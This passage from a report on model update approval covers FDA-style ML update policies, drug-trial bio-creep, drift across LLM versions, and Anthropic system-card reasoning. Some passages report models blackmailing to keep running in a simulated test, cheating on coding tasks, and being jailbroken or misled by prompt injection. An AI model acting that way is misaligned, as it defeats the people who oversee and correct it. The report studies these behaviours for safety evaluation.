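The Reset policy did well in the second simulation because its standard rose as the model in use improved. When the proposals later got worse, they got worse on both measures at once, so they failed the requirement to improve on at least one. Reset had failed in the first simulation because it accepted proposals that gained a little on one measure while losing more on the other, and the second simulation had no such proposals.

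Although Baseline failed, the model in use at the end was still better than the first one. If the first model was acceptable, patients never had a model below that level, but they did lose improvements they had already had. In the first simulation, Reset left patients with a model clearly worse than the one reviewers had originally accepted. Reset's failure is more serious for someone worried about cumulative drift away from a full assessment.

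Comparing each new model with all earlier approved models worked in both simulations. A new model must be acceptable compared with the first model, which prevents gradual decline, and with the best model so far, which prevents the loss of earlier gains. In the second simulation, the final score with this method was 0.799, only slightly below the 0.801 for Reset.

### The error budget

More tests mean more chances to make a mistake. If each test has a 5% risk of wrongly approving a bad update, and a developer submits 15 bad updates, up to 0.75 of them will be approved on average. If the developer keeps submitting bad updates, one will eventually be approved.

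BAC deals with this by limiting bad approvals. An approval is bad if the new model is unacceptable compared with any previously approved model. The policy keeps the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of 15 time points below 0.2. Each new proposal uses part of that allowance, which becomes available again when the test leaves the window. Spread evenly over 15 proposals, the allowance would give each test about a 1.3% risk of a bad approval.

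The comparisons with several earlier models do not each need a separate share of the allowed risk of error. Under the policy, they run in order from the oldest model to the newest and stop at the first failure. A bad proposal is therefore accepted only if it wrongly passes the first comparison it should fail, so the risk is that of a single test.

The length of the window is a compromise. If the window never ended, the policy would use up its budget without getting any back, and eventually could approve almost nothing. A very short window could let mistakes build up over the years.

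BABR refills the budget when the product improves. From time to time, the policy makes an approved model the new benchmark, after data have shown that it is better than the previous one. It limits the number of bad approvals in proportion to the number of benchmarks. Feng and colleagues based the limit on benchmarks rather than approvals because a manufacturer could easily inflate the number of approvals by switching back and forth between two models that are each acceptable compared with the other. Switching would not add benchmarks, since each new one has to be better than the last.

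### What the stricter policies cost and where they fail

Strict policies also hold back good updates. In a third simulation, the developer retrained the same kind of model as more patient data arrived. Average specificity over the run was 0.858 under BAC and BABR, 0.879 under Reset and 0.928 under a policy that approved every update. By the end, the policies that allowed updates had reached nearly the same scores, because improvements that were at first too small for the tests to confirm eventually grew large enough.

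The disadvantage of the strict policies is less clear in a fourth simulation, in which each proposal was 4% better than the model in use. The 2019 text reports that the final models under BABR and Reset differed by 4% on average, but its table of results gives 0.802 for both policies on both measures. The averages over the whole run do differ in the table, by 0.013 (0.757 against 0.770 for specificity). In the journal version, *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device* (2021), Feng and colleagues repeat the 4% figure, but the main text has no table of results to check it against. The 2019 table seems more consistent with the rest of the simulation, since all the policies that allowed updates ended between 0.801 and 0.803, as though they had reached the same limit. Whichever figure is right, the strict policies improved more slowly in this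 simulation.

Change in the model's environment is a greater problem. The budget is meant for a constant patient population and data source. Feng and colleagues also simulated performance that rose and fell over time, with proposed updates that were worse than the current model on average but looked better at certain moments. BAC approved bad updates and ended with a specificity of 0.632, while the first model, if never updated, ended at 0.772. Part of that gap depends on when the simulation stopped, because the two models peaked at different times. The gap was much smaller when averaged over the whole run, at 0.687 against 0.711.

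The budget also depends on fresh data. Feng and colleagues' policies test each proposal on patients who arrive after the developer has submitted it, so the developer cannot have tuned the model to their data. The FDA describes follow-up research on reusing one central benchmark dataset, because assembling a new one for every minor change may not be practical. AI developers often reuse tests too, and successive versions can then score higher on a test while getting no better, or even worse, at what it is meant to measure.

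The simulated classifiers are also judged on only two measures, both with known correct answers, while the developer of a general-purpose language model may have to track hundreds, some of which are hard to score. With more measures, a new version is more likely to improve on at least one, so requiring such an improvement would exclude very few versions. Rejecting worse versions would then depend almost entirely on the margins set for the other measures.

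Even for the simple case, Feng and colleagues doubt that an automatic policy can run forever, because it cannot limit mistakes indefinitely without rejecting many good updates. They suggest that human experts could do a comprehensive analysis every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling the updates in between.

### Bio-creep in drug trials

Drug researchers have worried about chains of comparisons for longer than AI researchers have. If a treatment is known to prevent death or serious illness, researchers generally can't ethically give some patients a placebo to test a new one. Instead, they compare the new treatment with the existing one and accept it unless it is worse by more than a set margin. They may accept a small loss of benefit because the new drug has fewer side effects or is easier to take. Bio-creep occurs when the slightly worse drug then becomes the standard for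 the next trial.

*Current issues in non-inferiority trials* (Fleming, 2007) lists bio-creep among the risks of repeated trials of this kind. Fleming says the most important challenge in designing them is to show that the old drug still works as well as it did in its original trials. Researchers call this the constancy assumption. Fleming imagines a trial that compares a new antibiotic with vancomycin after many of the bacteria have become resistant to vancomycin. The two drugs might produce similar results because neither works. An AI safeguard may similarly lose its effect as users learn to get round it, and a new version with an equally outdated safeguard would still match its predecessor.

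Fleming recommends a margin that makes the new drug keep a meaningful part of the old one's benefit over placebo, for example at least half. If every drug keeps exactly half of its predecessor's benefit, the second drug has half of the first one's benefit, the third a quarter and the fourth an eighth. Unlike a margin of a fixed number of points, this one keeps every drug in the chain better than a placebo, but the benefit soon becomes too small to matter.

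Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated chains of trials to see how often a chain would go wrong. Each chain had one placebo-controlled trial followed by ten non-inferiority trials, with 500 patients in each group, and they simulated 1,000 chains for each set of conditions. New drugs had to keep at least half of the existing drug's effect. In some simulations the new drugs were on average as good as the first drug, and in others they were worse.

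They found that bio-creep was rare unless the constancy assumption failed. They modelled that failure by supposing that the drugs work in only some patients. In one version, the share of patients who could benefit fell from 95% in the first trial to 45% in the last, as might happen if people who had already found an effective drug stopped volunteering.

This is good evidence against treating bio-creep as inevitable, but three features of the simulations made it less likely:

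- Bio-creep meant that a trial had led to approval of a drug that was useless or harmful. A chain that lost two-thirds of its benefit would not have counted. *A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials* (2015) uses a broader definition, under which a meaningful loss of benefit is enough.
- In most of the simulations, the next trial used the approved drug with the highest estimated effect as its standard. A new drug that seemed slightly worse could get approval without becoming the next standard.
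- The researchers kept estimating each drug's effect against placebo, and they added the uncertainty of every trial in the chain to the estimate. The longer the chain, the better a new drug had to perform to pass.

Comparing each AI model only with its predecessor provides none of these protections. The latest release becomes the standard whether or not it is the safest so far, and nobody adds up the uncertainty that has accumulated since the last full assessment. So the finding that bio-creep is rare in well-designed drug trials doesn't apply to these comparisons.

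The constancy assumption sometimes fails. *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting*, a 2011 conference abstract, refers to several treatments whose advantage over placebo has shrunk over time.

Data from real trials are fairly reassuring on average. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, searched a large US register for every non-inferiority trial from 2000 to 2007 and obtained results for 63 of the 74 completed trials that met their criteria. The new treatments were on average slightly better than the old ones, which Beryl and Vach had not expected. They concluded that a decline was "not imminent, at least on average", though some of the approved treatments might truly be worse.

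A later study from the same group, Gladstone and Vach's *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation of Treatment* (2014), is less reassuring about the margins themselves. It examined the margins of 174 trials. Among trials with a yes-or-no outcome, the existing treatment succeeded in 82% of patients on average, and the median margin was 10 percentage points. If two successive treatments were each worse than the one before by that full margin, the success rate would fall to 62%.

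Gladstone and Vach then simulated each trial to see how well its margin would filter out worse treatments. If 69% of the treatments entering trials were truly worse than the existing ones, a treatment that passed would have a 56% chance of being worse in the median trial. That figure depends heavily on the 69%, which is an assumption. If half the treatments entering trials were worse, on average 36% of those that passed would be worse. Gladstone and Vach think half may now be closer to the truth, because two reviews of completed trials, one of them by their own group, found an average difference close to zero.

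An average difference close to zero suggests that drug trials resemble the random steps that partly cancel. But the reviews average over all of medicine, so progress in one field could offset a steady decline in another. They are also indirect evidence about chains, because trials are assessed separately and no series of treatments is followed from its first placebo trial to its latest member.

*A victim of its own progress*, a 2026 article on preventing migraine, argues that the risk of small accepted differences adding up "is not theoretical" in that field, because one class of drugs now includes several products with similar but not identical effects. It recommends tying the margin at least partly to the original placebo-controlled trials.

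In other cases, the research design makes every step go in the same direction. To find the shortest course of treatment that still works, researchers might show that a slightly shorter course is non-inferior, adopt it as the new standard, and then test an even shorter one. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* avoids this by testing all the durations in the same trial, so researchers can see how the cure rate changes over the whole range.

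## How far language models have moved across successive versions

OpenAI's best models have become steadily more capable since 2025. Changes in behaviour are less regular. A new version may refuse fewer requests or mark the same essays more harshly than its predecessor, and the next version may continue the change or undo it. Few researchers have run the same test on every version in a lineage, so most of the evidence covers only two or three versions. Researchers also measure change from the oldest version they happened to test, which may not have had a full assessment.

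### Capability

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single test can't distinguish between models that all do well on it, but the combined scale can still be used to compare models released years apart. An index value means little by itself, so Epoch also estimates the score a model with a given value would get on each test.

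OpenAI set several records on the index from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The table gives Epoch AI's score for each record-setting release.

| Release | Index score | Change from OpenAI's previous record | Change from GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.8 | +3.8 | +3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.2 | +2.4 | +6.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.6 | +2.4 | +8.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 167 | +8.4 | +17 |

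If reviewers had compared each model with the one above it in the table and treated a gain of up to 5 points as no real change, they would have seen a real change only in Astra. They would have judged GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 unchanged, although GPT-5.5 was 8.6 points above GPT-5.

Steps this small are also hard to distinguish from measurement error. For o1 and o3, two earlier OpenAI models, Epoch's 90% intervals extend 1 to 2 points on either side of the score. GPT-5.4's gain of 2.4 points is only slightly larger, while error could hardly explain a gain of 17 points.

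Developers aim for more capability in every release, so a rise is expected, but the table makes it look more regular than it was. The table lists only models that set a record, so it can't show a decline. It also skips at least one release. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out after GPT-5.5. The apparent jump of 8.4 points therefore covers more than one step in the lineage.

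The size of a step depends on the measure too. Artificial Analysis put Astra 4 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on one version of its index and 6 points ahead on another, both from September 2026. Epoch AI also re-estimates its scores between tables. o1 has 142.3 points in the table for Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and 142.7 in a later table. That difference is small, but anyone adding up steps should take them all from the same table.

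A higher average can hide losses on particular questions. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared five pairs of neighbouring versions from four families of open models, whose parameters anyone can download. They looked for questions that the old version answered correctly and the new one got wrong. Asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 gave the expected answer, the blue whale, but Qwen3 answered "howler monkey". On a set of 164 programming problems, the old versions solved between 43 and 125, after exclusions, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of the problems that its predecessor had solved. Each model had only one attempt per problem, so an old version may have got some right by luck.

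### Trust scores over three generations

In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same tests on three successive generations of four open model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). They used 200 questions from each of five tests, covering truthfulness (TruthfulQA), fairness (BBQ and CrowS-Pairs) and safety (ToxiGen and XSTest), and averaged each score over three prompt wordings. Each line had two version changes, so the five tests gave them 40 score changes to examine across the four lines.

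Scores changed by an average of 8 percentage points, up or down, from one generation to the next, and fell in 19 of the 40 steps. Fan and colleagues roughly estimate that the limited number of questions would by itself produce changes of about 2.2 points.

Some scores moved steadily, some jumped and some returned to where they began:

| Line and test | Three scores (%) | First step | Second step | First to third |
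|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi, XSTest | 51.6, 65.2, 74.7 | +13.6 | +9.5 | +23.1 |
| Gemma, TruthfulQA | 44.8, 35.2, 29.7 | −9.6 | −5.5 | −15.1 |
| Gemma, BBQ | 31.7, 30.3, 65.0 | −1.4 | +34.7 | +33.3 |
| Qwen, BBQ | 40.7, 65.0, 43.0 | +24.3 | −22.0 | +2.3 |
| Mistral, TruthfulQA | 50.8, 51.2, 50.0 | +0.4 | −1.2 | −0.8 |

Across all 20 combinations of model line and test, the directions of the steps between generations look random. The two steps went in the same direction in nine cases and in opposite directions in eleven. The average absolute change from the first generation to the third was 10.8 points. It would have been 16 points if every second step had gone in the same direction as the first, and the expected average would have been 11.1 if a coin toss had decided the direction of each step.

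Cumulative drift still appears in individual cases. If reviewers had accepted a loss of up to 10 points at each step, Gemma would have passed both comparisons on TruthfulQA despite ending 15.1 points below its first generation. Qwen would have passed both on XSTest, which tests whether a model refuses the right requests, despite losing 10.5 points in total.

These generations differ in size as well as in their developers' choices about trust. Gemma grew from 7 to 12 billion parameters over the three generations, and Yi from 6 to 9 billion. Fan and colleagues also ran the models in compressed form and used non-standard versions of four of the five tests. They don't extend their results to larger or commercial models.

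In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, Lee and Wang (2026) compared three versions of Llama, each with 70 billion parameters, so that differences in size would not affect the comparison. They gave each model a real person's answers to one psychological questionnaire and had it complete a different one as that person. They checked whether the simulated answers produced the same correlations between questionnaires as real people's answers.

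The average error in the correlations was 0.383 for Llama 3, 0.320 for Llama 3.1 and 0.403 for Llama 3.3. It fell by 0.063 and then rose by 0.083, so the net change of 0.020 was much smaller than either step. Lee and Wang used only 14 pairs of questionnaires, and they treat the exact ranking as uncertain.

### Five versions of Claude Opus

Anthropic released five versions of its Claude Opus model between February and September 2026, and two researchers have each run one fixed test on all five. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had them review the same 24 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 requests such as "Name a tree", to measure how often each model gave the same answer as the others.

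Parikh's score is in bits. A low score means a model gives the usual answers, and each extra bit means its answers are on average half as likely among the other models.

| Version | Papers rated for acceptance (Guo) | Change | One-word score in bits (Parikh) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 82% | – | 1.14 | – |
| Opus 4.7 | 46% | −36 | 1.12 | −0.02 |
| Opus 4.8 | 54% | +8 | 1.21 | +0.09 |
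| Opus 5 | 17% | −37 | 1.67 | +0.46 |
| Opus 5.5 | 12% | −5 | 1.35 | −0.32 |

The acceptance share fell by 70 points overall, nearly all of it in two large drops separated by a small rise. Someone comparing Opus 5.5 only with Opus 5 would have seen a difference of about one paper. Human reviewers gave the same papers accepting ratings in 31% of their reviews, so Opus went from being far more lenient than people to much stricter.

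Guo's further checks make chance an unlikely explanation, despite the small sample of 24 papers. When he ran Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 again on the same papers, each changed its verdict on only one. In a preregistered test on 183 randomly drawn submissions, the share of papers accepted fell from 62% under Opus 4.6 to 10% under Opus 5.5, and no paper received a better verdict from Opus 5.5. Telling both versions that about 30% of submissions are accepted widened the gap on the original 24 papers to 79 percentage points.

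Opus 5.5 also wrote harsher criticism than Opus 4.6. Guo removed the scores and recommendations from both versions' reviews and had an OpenAI model rate the papers using only the criticism that was left. The model rated at least 35% of the papers worth accepting based on Opus 4.6's criticism, but only 1% based on Opus 5.5's. The two versions still ranked papers in a broadly similar order, with a correlation of 0.73 on a separate set of 57 papers. A conference that used Opus to rank papers would have noticed less change than one that used a fixed pass mark.

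Guo compared eleven pairs of successive model generations from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The acceptance share fell by 25 to 71 points in six pairs and changed by no more than 12 points in the other five. The large changes were all decreases, unlike those in the open models' trust scores.

Parikh's scores for Opus, which are based on one-word answers, hardly changed between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, while the acceptance share fell by 36 points. Both measures changed sharply between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. In Opus 5.5, Parikh's scores moved part of the way back, while the acceptance share fell a little further. A reviewer who checked only one of these properties would have learned little about the other.

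Other developers' models show the same variety on Parikh's test. The GPT line became more conventional, falling from 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and Gemini, Grok and Qwen also became more conventional. DeepSeek's March 2025 version of V3 scored 1.61 bits, V3.2 scored 3.23, and V4 Pro scored 1.81. The net change from V3 to V4 Pro was only 0.20 bits, although each step changed the score by more than 1.4 bits. According to DeepSeek's release documents, V3.2 continued from the same pretraining as V3, so Parikh attributes the jump to later training.

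Some of the downward trend across developers may come from comparing large models with small ones. Gemini's decline, for example, is measured from a Pro model to a smaller Flash model. When Parikh compared only models of similar rank, the overall trend became too weak to distinguish from chance, although GPT, Grok, Gemini Flash and the largest Qwen models still became more conventional.

### Essay marking

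In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark 977 Portuguese practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models included three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-priced line. Sonnet 4.5's marks averaged 45 points higher than Sonnet 4's, and Sonnet 4.6's averaged 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5's. Sonnet 4.6's marks therefore averaged 88 points lower than Sonnet 4's.

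Sunkavalli had two versions each of three other lines:

- From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, marks fell by 19 points.
- From Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite, they rose by 125.
- From Llama 3.3 to Llama 4, they fell by 71.

All of these changes, including both Sonnet steps, were larger than chance would explain. A school that replaced Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 as its marker could have wrongly concluded that its pupils' writing had become much worse.

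The shift depended on the essays as well as the models. Sunkavalli also collected marks for 1,400 English essays, and on those Sonnet 4.6 gave higher marks than Sonnet 4.5, by about 3% of the scale on average. Someone who checked the new version only on English essays would have missed the large drop in Portuguese marks.

### Refusals and jailbreaks

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compares an older and a newer model from each of four families that accept both images and text. The newer GPT and Claude models gave far fewer standard refusals than the older ones. Mistral's Pixtral gave slightly fewer, and Qwen gave more. The paper covers only one version change per family, which is too few to tell whether the changes would add up over successive versions.

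Fewer refusals may be an improvement if the model was refusing harmless requests. The scoring also favours models that refuse a lot, because a refusal counts as the least harmful kind of answer. Claude had the highest refusal rates in both rounds of testing, which helped keep its harm scores low.

*The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that refusal and compliance vary less within a model family than between families, including over several generations of Llama and Qwen, but with so few generations per family, the difference was not statistically significant. Qwen refused few harmless requests in every generation tested. A family can still drift even if it differs widely from others. On a different test drawn from the same dataset, ToxiGen, Fan and colleagues found that Qwen's score fell from 71.3% to 61.7% between its first and third generations.

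A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. *JailMeter* (2026) covers 11 jailbreak methods used against four Llama models and eight GPT models. The attacks generally succeeded less often against the newer models in each family. Smaller models sometimes resisted only because they couldn't follow the attack's complicated instructions, so a falling success rate is better evidence of improved safeguards when the models have similar ability.

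The improvement doesn't always last. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. Comparing Fable 5.1 with its predecessor would show the problem more clearly than comparing it with the older Opus 4.8, because the rate tripled from Fable 5, a rise of 5.5 points, but was only 2.4 points higher than for Opus 4.8. Opus and Fable are different product lines, however, so only the change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is between versions of the same line.

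None of these studies tracks sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or deception across successive versions of a model. TruthfulQA comes closest, but it tests whether a model repeats common false beliefs, which can result from error rather than deception.

### When the test changes too

Comparing jailbreak rates published in different years is much less reliable than testing the versions side by side. MLCommons, an industry consortium, measures how much more often models give unsafe answers under attack than without one. The average increase was 19.8 percentage points in an early release of its benchmark and 7.6 points in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026). MLCommons warns against reading the drop as evidence that models have become safer, because it had changed the models tested, the prompts, the attacks and how it judged answers.

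The choice of judge can affect an attack's measured success rate more than any change between versions. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured a 96% success rate for one kind of attack when they searched the answers for set keywords, but only 2.7% when another model judged them. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the same attack with different system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives its model, and found that even ordinary instructions unrelated to safety could greatly change the success rate.

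Reasoning settings have a similar effect. Many recent models can work through a problem before answering, and users or developers can turn this off. Parikh tested 25 such models both ways. They averaged 1.54 bits with their usual settings and 2.10 with reasoning off. This difference is larger than most of the steps between Opus versions.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found a case in which a change in a model's behavior almost disappeared when reasoning was on. He trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, varying the share that was harmful, and tested whether it would decline offers of more resources or influence than its task needed. With reasoning off, the version trained on three-quarters harmful advice declined 30.4 percentage points less often than a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning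 on, it declined 1.2 points less often, which was within the noise.

Kaplan created this drift deliberately, so it isn't evidence that developers' releases drift in the same way, but it does show that a comparison at the default setting can miss a large change.

Kaplan also calculated the smallest change his tests would detect 80% of the time. For the dispositions of self-interest and acceptance of human oversight, this was about 3 to 11 points, depending on the model and its settings. For harmful requests, where he had only 35 questions, it was 11 to 23 points. A test of that size would usually miss a change like the 5.5-point rise in successful attacks on Fable 5.1. Kaplan reviewed earlier research on deployed models and found no study that reported how small a change it could detect.

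### Versions that outsiders cannot hold fixed

Outside researchers usually reach commercial models through a company's servers, where the software that runs a model may change along with the model. Sunkavalli used a single hosting service and could not separate the two kinds of change. Partway through his study, the provider restricted access to Sonnet 4, so he has no English marks from it. Parikh requested answers without random variation, but the request had no effect on 47 of the 105 routes to the models.

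Kaplan also describes a 2026 study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using a model name that the provider could switch to updated versions. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the two tests.

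## Where AI release reviews rely on an earlier model

A release review can rely on an earlier model more in some parts than in others. Anthropic publishes a system card with each major release, describing the model's tests and safeguards. In the cards for its Claude Opus models, it mostly compares everyday behaviour with that of the previous version. For the most serious risks, such as help with making biological weapons, its main argument in 2026 was that a new Opus was no more capable than a model it had already examined from another Claude line. It also measures some abilities against thresholds that don't depend on an earlier model. Other developers may rely on earlier models more or less than Anthropic does.

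### A small update to a fully assessed model

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a wide range of safety tests and its first detailed assessment of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) describes Opus 4.1, released that August, as an incremental improvement.

Under Anthropic's safety policy at the time, a model needed a new comprehensive assessment only if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one, for example after a fourfold rise in effective compute. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.1 did not meet this threshold. The policy used the last comprehensively assessed model as a fixed reference for later models. Because Opus 4.1 was the first update after Opus 4, its fixed reference was also its immediate predecessor.

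Anthropic ran only automated tests for catastrophic risks on Opus 4.1. It did not run uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, or expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw out harmful abilities. It considered its government partners' assessments of Opus 4 still relevant, so it did not arrange new tests with them. It also kept the ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards it had applied to Opus 4 as a precaution.

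Most results were close. Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.8% of harmful requests, compared with 97.3% for Opus 4, and solved 18 of 35 hacking challenges, compared with 16. In simulated conversations, it cooperated with extreme misuse about 25% less often. It was slightly worse on some tests of reward hacking, in which a model meets the literal requirements of a task without really doing it. On one set of coding problems, it cheated 12% of the time, compared with 9% for Opus 4.

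A close match can mean that both models behave badly. Anthropic put the two in a simulated scenario where blackmail was the only way they could keep running. Their blackmail rates did not differ significantly, and Anthropic called both "concerningly high".

Anthropic also used the addendum to correct the original assessment, which had reported that Opus 4 cheated on 5% of a set of impossible coding tasks when told not to. The correct figure was 19%. Opus 4.1 scored 18%, so comparing it with the published 5% would have wrongly suggested a sharp rise in cheating. Even a full assessment can contain errors that distort later comparisons.

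Anthropic gave the next version, Opus 4.5, its own detailed assessment, including a comprehensive study of its alignment, rather than relying on Opus 4.1 in the same way. It also did this kind of assessment for Opus 4.6.

### A more capable model as a ceiling

In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model more capable than any Opus and not open to general use. Anthropic could then argue that a new, weaker Opus posed no greater danger than Mythos Preview, since it presumably lacked any dangerous ability that Mythos Preview lacked. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by the blogger thezvi, accepted this reasoning for Opus 4.7.

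A ceiling prevents the gradual rise that predecessor comparisons allow only if it stays fixed, and this one has moved. Anthropic described its next frontier model as the most capable it had trained, and released it as Fable 5, for general use with extra safeguards, and as Mythos 5, for a few trusted partners with those safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports a further advance.

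The table covers three Opus releases. Details for the later two, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for each.

| Release | Compared with | Run afresh | Left out | Carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1, August 2025 | Opus 4, assessed in full three months earlier | Automated tests of behaviour, weapons knowledge, hacking and AI research | Uplift trials, expert red-teaming, government testing | Outside assessments of Opus 4; ASL-3 safeguards |
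| Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Opus 4.7 for behaviour; Mythos Preview for catastrophic risks | Automated tests; alignment assessment; some outside testing | Uplift trials and expert red-teaming on chemical and biological weapons | Red-teamers' findings on Mythos Preview and chemical weapons; its alignment-risk analysis |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | Opus 4.8 for behaviour; Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for catastrophic risks | Automated tests; alignment assessment; some outside testing | Uplift trials and expert red-teaming on chemical and biological weapons | Alignment-risk rating from Mythos Preview and Fable 5; weapons safeguards from Opus 4.8; most hacking safeguards from Fable 5 |

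Anthropic used this argument to assess the chemical weapons risk of Opus 4.8. Specialists had red-teamed Mythos Preview and found that it was good at pulling together published research but sometimes made careless errors that would cause an attempt to fail. They did not red-team Opus 4.8. Anthropic relied instead on automated tests, all of them about biology except one on organic chemistry. Opus 4.8 was no more capable than Mythos Preview on these tests overall, so Anthropic considered its chemical risk "bounded by these prior findings".

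Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on some tests. On nine general life-science tests, it beat Mythos Preview on one, tied on another and did worse on seven. In a separate test, models had to design DNA that would get past the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders. Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic blamed the zero mainly on a grading script that had penalised a reasonable approach, and it does not use this test to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The explanation is plausible, but a faulty test could also overrate the stronger model, and then the ceiling would be lower than reviewers think.

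A weaker model can also create risks that a stronger one doesn't, if more people can use it. Because Opus 4.8 was for general release, Anthropic separately analysed dangers that its restricted model had not raised to the same extent, such as a model undermining research at other AI companies or decisions inside governments.

### When the new model reaches the ceiling

By July, the gap between Opus and its ceiling, Mythos, had almost closed. On a test of virology questions with images, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56, while Opus 4.8 had scored 0.47. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, a difference too small to be meaningful.

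Anthropic still concluded that Mythos 5 was the stronger model for developing novel weapons, and gave this as its reason for leaving out expert red-teaming and uplift trials. It based the conclusion on signs that Opus 5 handles long, open-ended projects badly. In its most detailed example, a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to run a protein-design project by itself. The goal was 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a near-identical one.

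Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. Anthropic twice gave the same project to an early snapshot of Opus 5. In one run it gave up on avoiding the near-identical protein and produced 17 unranked designs, and in the other it produced nothing. It got stuck verifying its own work both times.

Three runs are weak support for skipping the most demanding tests, and Anthropic acknowledges that it has not done such experiments at scale. The weakness seen in those runs is also a working habit, which a later update or better instructions from a user might correct. The two models scored about the same on the automated tests, where Anthropic had far more data. The argument for skipping expert tests is weakest when a new model is this close to the model used as its upper limit.

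The review relies on a longer chain of earlier documents for the risk that a model will itself act against its developer's wishes. Anthropic found Opus 5 no more worrying than Fable 5 and left its overall rating unchanged from Fable 5's card and an earlier analysis of Mythos Preview, so a reader who wants the full reasoning has to read both. Much of the evidence was new, however. Anthropic ran an alignment assessment, in which Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model tested, and monitored how it behaved when employees used it.

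The unchanged rating was "very low", but higher than for the models before Mythos Preview. Once that frontier model had raised the risk, later models could rise to the same level without changing the company's overall assessment. This seems to have happened in the cheaper Sonnet line. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 reports that the model does not advance the company's capability frontier, yet poses a higher alignment risk than previous Sonnets.

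### Everyday behaviour, version by version

For refusals, child safety, bias and similar matters, Anthropic's cards come closest to a chain of comparisons between successive models. They report that Opus 4.1 did about as well as Opus 4, Opus 4.8 generally did as well as Opus 4.7 or better, and Opus 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8. None of these comparisons shows how Opus 5 compares with Opus 4.

The published scores don't show whether drift has accumulated either, because the tests keep changing. Before testing Opus 4.1, Anthropic added topics to its harmful-request test and replaced some of the prompts, so it reran Opus 4 on the new version, which made the comparison fair. But if a developer reruns only its recent models whenever a test changes, each older model eventually drops out of the series. For Opus 5, Anthropic added tests on elections, updated its test of influence campaigns and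 dropped a hacking benchmark on which the best models were already scoring near the maximum.

Anthropic's capability index avoids this problem because each update recalculates the scores of all the models together. Newer models can therefore still be compared with Claude Sonnet 3.5 from June 2024, whose score is fixed at 130.

Comparing each version with its predecessor does catch sudden changes. Opus 4.8 was somewhat easier than Opus 4.7 to mislead by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. Anthropic reported this and found that its safeguards closed the gap in practice. Opus 5 was then harder to mislead this way than Opus 4.8.

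Hacking ability rose sharply from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. In a test of attacks on the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, Opus 4.8 produced two complete attacks and Opus 5 produced 99, not far below Mythos 5's 132. Anthropic responded by giving Opus 5 safeguards against hacking like those of Fable 5, except that Opus 5 may look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic then gave Opus 5.5 safeguards of "a similar class" to those of Fable 5.1.

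### Thresholds that involve no earlier model

A fixed threshold can reveal cumulative drift because a model's distance from it doesn't depend on earlier models. On a set of 42 hard software-engineering problems, Opus 4 solved 16.6 on average and Opus 4.1 solved 18.4. Anthropic had set its threshold at 21, half of the problems. Two more gains of the same size would have taken a model past it, even if each gain had looked minor when compared with the previous version.

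Anthropic applied such thresholds to a group of AI research tasks. The scores in its cards for Opus 4.1 and Opus 5 cover more than a year of releases.

| Task | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 5 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
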